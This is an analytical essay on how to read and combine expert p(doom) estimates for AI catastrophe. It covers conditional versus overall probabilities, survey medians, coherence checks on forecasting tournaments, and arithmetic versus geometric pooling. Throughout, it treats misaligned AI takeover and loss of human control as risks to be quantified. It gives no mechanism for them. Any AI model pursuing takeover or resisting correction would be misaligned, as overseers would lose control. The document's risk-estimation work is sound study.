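| Dividing by 81%, with a ten-year median lag | 36% | 95% |
| Dividing by 73%, with a ten-year median lag | 40% | 105% |

The last result is impossible, because the 38% covers every kind of existential catastrophe from AI, including takeover. At least one assumption behind it must be wrong. The lag could be shorter, or arrivals after 2070 could be more dangerous than earlier ones, which would lower the takeover risk given arrival by 2070. If later arrivals are safer, as most respondents to Lifland's poll thought, the share would be even higher, which would make the contradiction worse.

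The five members who weren't highly engaged in effective altruism before joining put takeover at 14%, transformative AI at 86% and catastrophe given AGI at 23%. With Lifland's method, those answers make takeover's share of the risk 71%. The group's answers support the claim that takeover is most of the risk, but they can't establish whether it is nearer 70% or 95%. It would have been more reliable to ask directly, "If AI causes an existential catastrophe, how likely is it to be a misaligned takeover?"

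Lifland called the 25% unconditional. It doesn't assume that the AI arrives, but it does assume that no other catastrophe comes first. If the whole gap between 81% and 73% came from earlier disasters, the chance of avoiding them would be 73 ÷ 81, or about 90%, and the overall probability of takeover by 2100 would be about 22.5%. Some of the gap probably comes from the different definitions of transformative AI and AGI, so the adjustment is likely to be smaller.

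### When a quoted figure could be either kind

In Growiec and Prettner's formula, p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. They choose values for p₁ and the probabilities of the three later steps so that the formula roughly reproduces quoted p(doom) figures. They say these values are only numerical illustrations that shouldn't be attributed to the people quoted, and that, to their knowledge, nobody has asked experts for these probabilities.

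One row illustrates the 50% attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. It gives arrival a probability of 70%, AI takeover 90%, misalignment from the start 40%, and later misalignment that the AI won't correct 60%. The risk given arrival is

90% × (40% + 60% × 60%) = 68.4%

and multiplying by 70% gives 48%, close to the quoted 50%. This treats Hinton's figure as an overall probability. If he meant the risk once transformative AI exists, the overall probability with the same p₁ would be 70% × 50% = 35%.

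That multiplication is correct if the 50% is conditional on arrival, but it counts the timeline twice if the 50% is an overall probability. The arithmetic doesn't show which it is. The figure comes from *List of p(doom) values*, maintained by PauseAI, a group campaigning for a pause in AI development. Its entry for Hinton is based on his remark "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, and adds that he had earlier mentioned 10%. The remark doesn't make clear whether he was assuming arrival, and an outcome that isn't good isn't necessarily doom. PauseAI warns that people on the list define doom differently and often give no time horizon.

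If the 50% is conditional, the other values in the row have to change. The 60% chance of later misalignment is too high, because even if every AI started out aligned, the risk given arrival would be 90% × 60% = 54%. If the chance of misalignment from the start stays at 40%, the chance of later misalignment has to fall from 60% to about 26%. How someone reads the 50% therefore affects how hard they think it is to keep an AI aligned.

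Other rows depend on the reading to different degrees:

| Person quoted | Quoted figure | Arrival in the row | Overall risk in the row | Overall risk if the quoted figure assumed arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 50% | 19% | 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% | 70% | 48% | 35% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | 95% | 73% | 67% |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | 100% | 15% | 10–20% |

The reading halves the result for Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks. It doesn't change the result for Musk, because Growiec and Prettner's illustration treats arrival as certain in his case. The arrival probabilities are Growiec and Prettner's own, so the table can't show how much the real figures would change.

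### Testing the repair on people who gave both figures

The question wording is known for one figure in Growiec and Prettner's table, the 0.38% for superforecasters. It is their median estimate, from the 2022 tournament, of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, with no assumption about arrival. Growiec and Prettner's illustration combines a 20% chance of arrival with a 1.9% risk given arrival.

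Some of the tournament's participants later gave conditional figures that can be used to check the repair. The superforecasters in the follow-up survey gave medians of 0.225% for AI-caused extinction by 2100 and 13% for AGI by 2070. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.7%, compared with the 1% they gave directly when told to assume AGI by 2070. For AI experts, the same division gives 10% (2% ÷ 20%), compared with their direct answer of 6%.

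The repair overshoots by about 70% in both cases, partly because the overall figures include extinctions that follow an arrival between 2070 and 2100, while the divisor only covers arrivals up to 2070. A probability of AGI by 2100 would be a better match, but the tournament's closest question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median for that was about 75%, which gives a risk of only 0.3%. The follow-up survey was about AI that could replace all human labour, and Bostrom might accept a less capable system as AGI.

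Depending on the definition and date of AGI, the repair therefore puts the superforecasters' conditional risk between 0.3% and 1.7%, a range that includes the 1% they gave directly. The 1% is itself an uncertain benchmark, because the follow-up question didn't require AI to be the cause. Dividing one group median by another also may not give the result a typical member would get by dividing their own two answers.

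A mismatch in the outcome deadline has a similar effect. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's premises put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 1% and the chance of AGI at 40%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 2.5%, but *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports a direct answer of 6% for a catastrophe by 2200 given AGI by 2070. The 2.5% excludes catastrophes after 2070, and combining it with an AGI timeline cannot account for them.

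### Two survey medians of 5%

The 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues produced similar numbers from different questions, but only some of them should be multiplied by the probability that the technology arrives. The survey asked every participant how the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence might turn out, assuming it will exist at some point. High-level machine intelligence meant machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey also asked each participant one of three questions about extinction that didn't assume arrival.

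| Question | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

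To get an overall probability from the 5% in the first row, a reader has to multiply it by the chance that the technology ever arrives. The 5% in the second row is already an overall probability, because respondents who doubted that dangerous AI would ever exist should have allowed for that in their answers. Readers could mistake it for a risk given arrival because it has no deadline.

Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 percentage points and left the median unchanged. At face value, this puts about 89% of the average risk within 100 years. But different people answered the two versions, and the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The gap may be small because respondents think dangerous AI will probably arrive well within a century, or because people asked about "future AI advances" don't think much beyond 100 years.

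The wording about human inability to control AI made a bigger difference. Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than the total. But the mean was 3.2 points higher, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. The phrase may have brought to mind a specific danger that people overlooked when they answered the general question.

The first row is hard to reconcile with the others. If only very capable AI can cause extinction, the risk given arrival must be at least as high as the overall risk. But the conditional mean is 9% and the overall mean is 16.2%, although both come from the same pool of people. Weaker AI could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. The question format may matter more, because the first question made respondents divide 100% among several kinds of outcome, while the others asked for a single probability.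 Dividing the 16.2% by a probability of arrival would move it further from the 9% that researchers gave when told to assume arrival.

PauseAI's list combines these results into one entry for machine learning researchers, with a median of 5–10% "depending on the question design". Anyone using the entry in a calculation needs to choose one of the survey's questions.

### Finding out which kind of figure it is

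The forum post *stop talking about p doom* argues that people should drop the term "p(doom)" because it can refer to many different things. Readers can clear up much of the confusion by asking the person who gave a p(doom) how they would change it in response to news about when AI will arrive.

| Question for the author | If the figure is an overall probability | If the figure assumes arrival |
|---|---|---|
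| Suppose you learned that transformative AI will never arrive. Would your figure change? | It would fall to almost zero | It would stay the same |
| Suppose you learned only that it will arrive by the date you have in mind. Would your figure change? | It would rise, unless you were already certain | It would stay the same |
| Could your figure be higher than your probability of arrival by the same date? | No, apart from any risk without arrival | Yes |

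Once the definitions and dates are clear, three more questions for the author show whether the figure can be combined with a new timeline:

- Does the figure set aside other disasters that might come first, as Samotsvety's 25% does?
- What probability of arrival did you have in mind when you chose it?
- Is it your own view of the arguments, or have you already adjusted it towards other people's opinions? If it is adjusted, the timeline should be too.

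For a published figure, readers may have to rely on the wording instead. "If", "given" and "assuming" usually introduce a condition, but the condition may not be arrival. If the first step of a multi-step model gives a probability that the technology arrives or becomes feasible, as Carlsmith's does, the final probability already includes a timeline.

If it isn't clear from the wording or from the author whether an estimate assumes that transformative AI arrives, a reader can calculate the result both ways. Suppose the reader gives transformative AI a 90% chance of arriving and wants to use Hinton's 50% estimate. If the 50% assumes arrival, the reader's overall probability is 45%. If the 50% is already an overall probability and Hinton gave arrival a 70% chance, as in Growiec and Prettner's illustration, the reader's overall probability is 50% × 90% ÷ 70%, or about 64%.

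## Combining answers from several people

A survey of experts may produce a column of timelines and a column of risks. Averaging each column and multiplying the two averages usually gives the wrong figure for the group's overall probability of catastrophe.

Suppose expert A gives transformative AI a 90% chance of arriving and puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it does. Expert B gives 20% and 5%.

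| | Chance of arrival | Risk given arrival | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Expert B | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Average | 55% | 27.5% | 23% |

The experts' overall probabilities average 23%, but multiplying the average timeline and risk probabilities (55% × 27.5%) gives only 15%. The 15% would be correct for four experts who each held a different combination of the two timelines and the two risks. The actual average is higher because the expert who expects AI to arrive is also the one who thinks it is dangerous.

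The gap of about 8 percentage points is the covariance of the two columns. A is 35 points above the average for arrival and 22.5 points above the average for risk, and B is below both averages by the same amounts. Multiplying each expert's two distances and averaging the results gives 35% × 22.5% = 7.9%. In general, with F for a person's probability of arrival and R for their risk given arrival,

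average of (F × R) = average F × average R + covariance of F and R

The covariance can also be negative. Carlsmith gave APS systems a 65% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, with a 7.9% risk if they did, while the reviewer David Wallace gave about 10% and 20%. Their overall probabilities, 5.1% and 2%, average 3.6%. Multiplying their average probability of feasibility by their average risk gives 5.2%, which is higher than either person's overall estimate.

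The safe procedure is to calculate each person's total before pooling. If people gave several arrival brackets, each person's products should be added together before they are combined with anyone else's.

A group may also want a single figure for the risk given arrival. Dividing the average overall probability by the average probability of arrival gives 23% ÷ 55%, or about 42%. This is much higher than the plain average of 27.5% because it weights each expert by their probability of arrival:

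(90% × 50% + 20% × 5%) ÷ (90% + 20%) = 42%

A gets 82% of the weight, which makes sense for a reader who thinks one of the two experts is right but can't tell which. Arrival is 4.5 times as likely if A is right, so AI's arrival would be evidence for A. A reader who already has a timeline and wants only the experts' opinions about the danger might reasonably prefer 27.5%, because B's doubts about arrival don't necessarily make B a worse judge of what would happen afterwards.

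### The 2026 summit survey

Separate summaries of risk and timing reveal little about how the two are related. In the February 2026 survey of people attending the Summit on Existential Security, for example, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, and several respondents said this definition made their dates later.

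Neither median represents the whole group's opinion. The mean risk was 34%, well above the median, because nine of the 59 respondents gave 70% or more. Those nine answers account for at least 10.7 of the mean's 34 percentage points. The mean is the right choice for a reader who wants to give every respondent's probability equal weight.

The respondents' median dates ranged from 2027 to 2045, and half of those dates fell between 2031 and 2036. This spread measures only how much the respondents disagreed about the midpoint. Each respondent could still be very unsure, as Kokotajlo was in January 2026, when his range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195.

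For the same reason, the survey does not imply a 73% chance of AGI by 2035, although 73% of respondents put their 50% date before the end of that year. Those respondents gave AGI by then a probability of at least 50%, and the rest gave it at most 50%, so the group's average probability could be anywhere from about 37% to 87%. Narrowing this range would have required asking respondents directly for their probability of AGI by 2035.

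Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation is weak (−0.25), so the dates account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk answers. With 59 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero.

Even a strong correlation between people would not reveal any one person's risk curve. Suppose A and B both have completely flat curves, at 50% and 5%. A splits the 90% chance of arrival into 80% early and 10% late, and B splits the 20% into 5% early and 15% late. Pooling their answers gives these risks:

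- early arrival: (80% × 50% + 5% × 5%) ÷ 85% = 47%
- late arrival: (10% × 50% + 15% × 5%) ÷ 25% = 23%

The pooled curve falls by half, although neither expert thinks the arrival date matters. It falls because most of the early probability comes from A and most of the late probability comes from B. The pooled curve would still fall if both experts thought late arrival was slightly more dangerous.

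Critics of the survey objected mainly to its sample. One attendee's colleague in the field thought the organisers had invited people who largely shared one set of views, and guessed that this group represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Other commenters pointed out that people who expect AGI to be far away have less reason to join the field, so selection probably makes the estimated dates earlier as well as the estimated risks higher. The results include only people who agreed to share their answers, which is another source of bias.

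The critic also complained that popular memos sent around before the event had promoted some of the priorities the survey then measured. The person who ran the survey replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that the answers showed a wide range of views. The memos were mostly about which risks deserve more money and staff, so they are a bigger problem for the survey's questions on that topic than for the 25% figure.

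The sample may also distort the correlation. If people join the field because they expect AGI soon or think it is very dangerous, the sample will leave out many people who believe neither, which would make early dates and high risks appear less closely linked than they are among people in general. A larger survey of the same community would have the same bias.

### A coherence check on the tournament

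A coherence check tests whether several stated probabilities could all belong to one consistent forecaster. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its follow-up survey provide enough numbers for such a test. Let U be a forecaster's probability that AI causes extinction by 2100, and R the probability that it does so if AGI arrives by 2070. U includes every extinction that follows AGI by 2070, so it must be at least R × F(2070). Rearranging gives

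F(2070) ≤ U ÷ R

For the people who answered the follow-up, Hadshar reports medians of 0.225% for U and 1% for R among superforecasters, and 2% and 6% among AI experts. A single forecaster who held both superforecaster medians could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%. With the AI experts' medians, the limit is 33%. The table compares these limits with the timelines in Hadshar's companion post.

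| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest consistent probability of AGI by 2070 | 22.5% | 33% |
| Follow-up survey: AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Tournament: Bostrom affirms by 2050 that AGI exists | 21% | 46% |
| Tournament: Bostrom affirms by 2100 that AGI exists | 75% | 87% |
| Tournament: median date for "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |

The probabilities from the follow-up survey pass the consistency check. For superforecasters, 13% × 1% accounts for 0.13 of the 0.225 percentage points, and the rest could come from AGI arriving between 2070 and 2100, or from weaker AI. The tournament's own timelines fail the check, because a straight line between the superforecasters' figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about a 43% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed AGI by 2070, and a constant yearly hazard gives 50%. The experts' timelines exceed their limit by 2050.

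The most likely explanation is that the questions describe different events. The follow-up defined AGI as AI that could replace human labour or have a comparable effect, while "advanced AI" only had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A system could do all that decades before AI replaced every worker. The groups also differ. Of the 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts who answered the follow-up, only 26 to 31 superforecasters and five experts had answered the Bostrom question.

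Medians can fail the check even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people think that AI can cause extinction only if AGI arrives by 2070:

| Forecaster | AGI by 2070 | Risk given AGI by 2070 | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

The numbers in each row multiply correctly, but the medians seem to imply that the chance of AGI is at most 0.1% ÷ 1% = 10%, when the median chance is 50%. Medians can also pass a consistency check when many of the individual answers are inconsistent, so the 13% is only weak evidence of coherence.

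The test is even weaker if respondents took the follow-up's conditional question literally, because it didn't name AI as the cause of extinction. U should then be the probability of extinction from any cause, for which the superforecasters' median in the tournament was also 1%. That raises the upper limit on the probability of AGI by 2070 to 100%, so the test rules nothing out.

Two other answers in the follow-up provide better evidence that people were inconsistent. The median AI expert gave the survey's growth-based version of transformative AI a 15% chance by 2070. For the same growth by 2100, the group's median was only 5%, although a later deadline can't lower the probability. Superforecasters' answers fell less, from 3.8% to 3%.

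Using medians doesn't explain this inconsistency, because if every person's answer for 2100 is at least as high as their answer for 2070, the median for 2100 must be at least as high too. Twenty-three AI experts answered each question. If the same 23 people answered both, at least one gave 15% or more for 2070 and 5% or less for 2100. The name "transformative AI" may have led respondents to think about powerful technology instead of the growth figure in the definition. If so, the risk figures conditional on transformative AI have the same problem.

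The Forecasting Research Institute could use the individual answers to run each check person by person and publish the share of people who fail. It could then recalculate the medians without those people to see how much their inconsistent answers affect them.

### Which average to use

The arithmetic mean gave 23% for A and B. One alternative is geometric pooling, which multiplies the probabilities that n people give to each outcome, takes the nth root, and rescales the results so that their probabilities add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

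The three possible outcomes are catastrophe after arrival, arrival without catastrophe, and no arrival. A gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and B gives them 1%, 19% and 80%.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Overall probability, pooling three outcomes | 23% | 10.4% |
| Overall probability, pooling only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" | 23% | 8.3% |
| Risk given arrival, pooling first and then assuming arrival | 42% | 19% |
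| Risk given arrival, assuming arrival first and then pooling | 27.5% | 19% |

The first two rows show an advantage of the arithmetic mean. It gives the same answer whether you add up the probabilities of outcomes before or after pooling, which *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls the marginalization property. Geometric pooling lacks it, so a forecaster could change the group's probability of catastrophe just by dividing the safe futures into more categories.

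The last two rows show an advantage of geometric pooling. Dietrich and List explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (2014) that it gives the same result whether people learn new information before or after they pool their opinions. They argue that without this property, someone could influence a group by choosing when to reveal a fact. They think the arithmetic mean can be justified as a fair procedure but not as the best use of the group's evidence.

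*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) rejects that requirement for people who start with different beliefs, and proposes a weaker one that the arithmetic mean satisfies. The example of A and B supports this, because if AI arrives, A has made a much better prediction than B, which is a good reason to give A more weight. Pooling with the arithmetic mean before assuming arrival does this automatically, while geometric pooling keeps their weights equal.

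A more basic problem with taking the geometric mean of the odds separately for each outcome is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, three experts each give 50% to a different one of three outcomes and 25% to each of the other two. Exactly one outcome must happen, but the method gives each of them 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The same would happen with probabilities for arrival brackets. A commenter replied that the results could be rescaled, but the post's author answered that a forecast for one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

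None of these averages is right when the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two people each arrive at 25% after seeing independent evidence. If both started at 50%, the combined evidence should move them to 10%. If both started at 10%, it should move them to 50%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying probabilities in such cases and adjusting for what everyone knew at the start. AI forecasters mostly read the same papers and discuss the same arguments, so multiplying their estimates would count much of the evidence several times.

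Track records give some support to geometric averages. One forum user compared ways of combining forecasts on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight. The geometric mean of the odds had an average squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Without the weighting, the arithmetic mean's error rose to 0.138, so using up-to-date forecasts mattered more than the choice of average. The ranking may not carry over to extinction, because these were ordinary questions with known answers.

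The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the tournament's medians were about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters on short-range questions. But short-range accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk, so giving the most accurate forecasters more weight would do little to settle whether the group's risk estimate is too high or too low.

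### The 1.6% headline

The choice of average made a large difference in an essay entered in the Future Fund's 2022 competition. The essay's headline estimate of the risk from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%, compared with the Future Fund's 15%. Both estimates assume that AGI is invented.

Forty-two people interested in AI risk answered a survey about six steps towards catastrophe, adapted from Carlsmith's premises. Pooling the answers for each step and multiplying the six results gave an 18.7% probability of catastrophe. Repeatedly picking one person's answer for each step at random and multiplying the six answers gave 5,000 further estimates. About half of these were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or higher. The geometric mean of their odds was equivalent to a probability of 1.6%, while their arithmetic mean was about 9.7%.

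The essay treats the 5,000 results as worlds we might live in. Several commenters objected that, on this interpretation, the law of total probability requires the arithmetic mean, because exactly one of the worlds is real. One commenter noted that 7.6% of the results were above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 7.6% × 35% = 2.7% to the mean, which is more than 1.6%.

The choice of averaging method can change whether a bet looks worth taking. Suppose the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 9%, which would imply an average loss of $11. Someone who turned down many such bets on that basis would miss out on a profit.

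The author replied that the geometric mean of the odds is a sensible default for combining forecasts, and that the best summary depends on the purpose. That defence works better for people's considered opinions than for the simulated results, because most of the 5,000 simulated combinations mixed answers from several people and may not match any respondent's beliefs.

Mixing different people's answers also removes the covariance between the steps. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If each step's answer comes from either person at random, the average total is only 2.6%.

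This effect is smaller in the survey data. When the author multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean was 17.3%, compared with 9.7% for the mixed answers, and the geometric mean of the odds was 2.3%, compared with 1.6%. The two calculations don't use exactly the same data because some people skipped questions, but respondents who were pessimistic about one step probably tended to be pessimistic about others. The author thought an error of this size was acceptable when the estimates varied by more than a factor of ten.

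The author's main reply was that a single average of either kind hides the most useful result, that the risk may be either very low or very high. He compared this to buying a house in an area where one electrician did dangerous work. If that electrician wired the house, the yearly risk of fire is 50%; otherwise it is 1%. If the overall risk is 10%, there is about an 18% chance that the house has the bad wiring.

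An insurer who can't inspect the house should base the premium on the 10%. The owner also needs to know about the two possibilities, because they make an inspection worth paying for. For the same reason, the essay's argument for more research into which kind of world we live in still holds despite the objection to its average. But a reader who wants one probability from the essay's simulation should use the 9.7%, and one who wants to give each respondent's own view equal weight should use the 17.3%.
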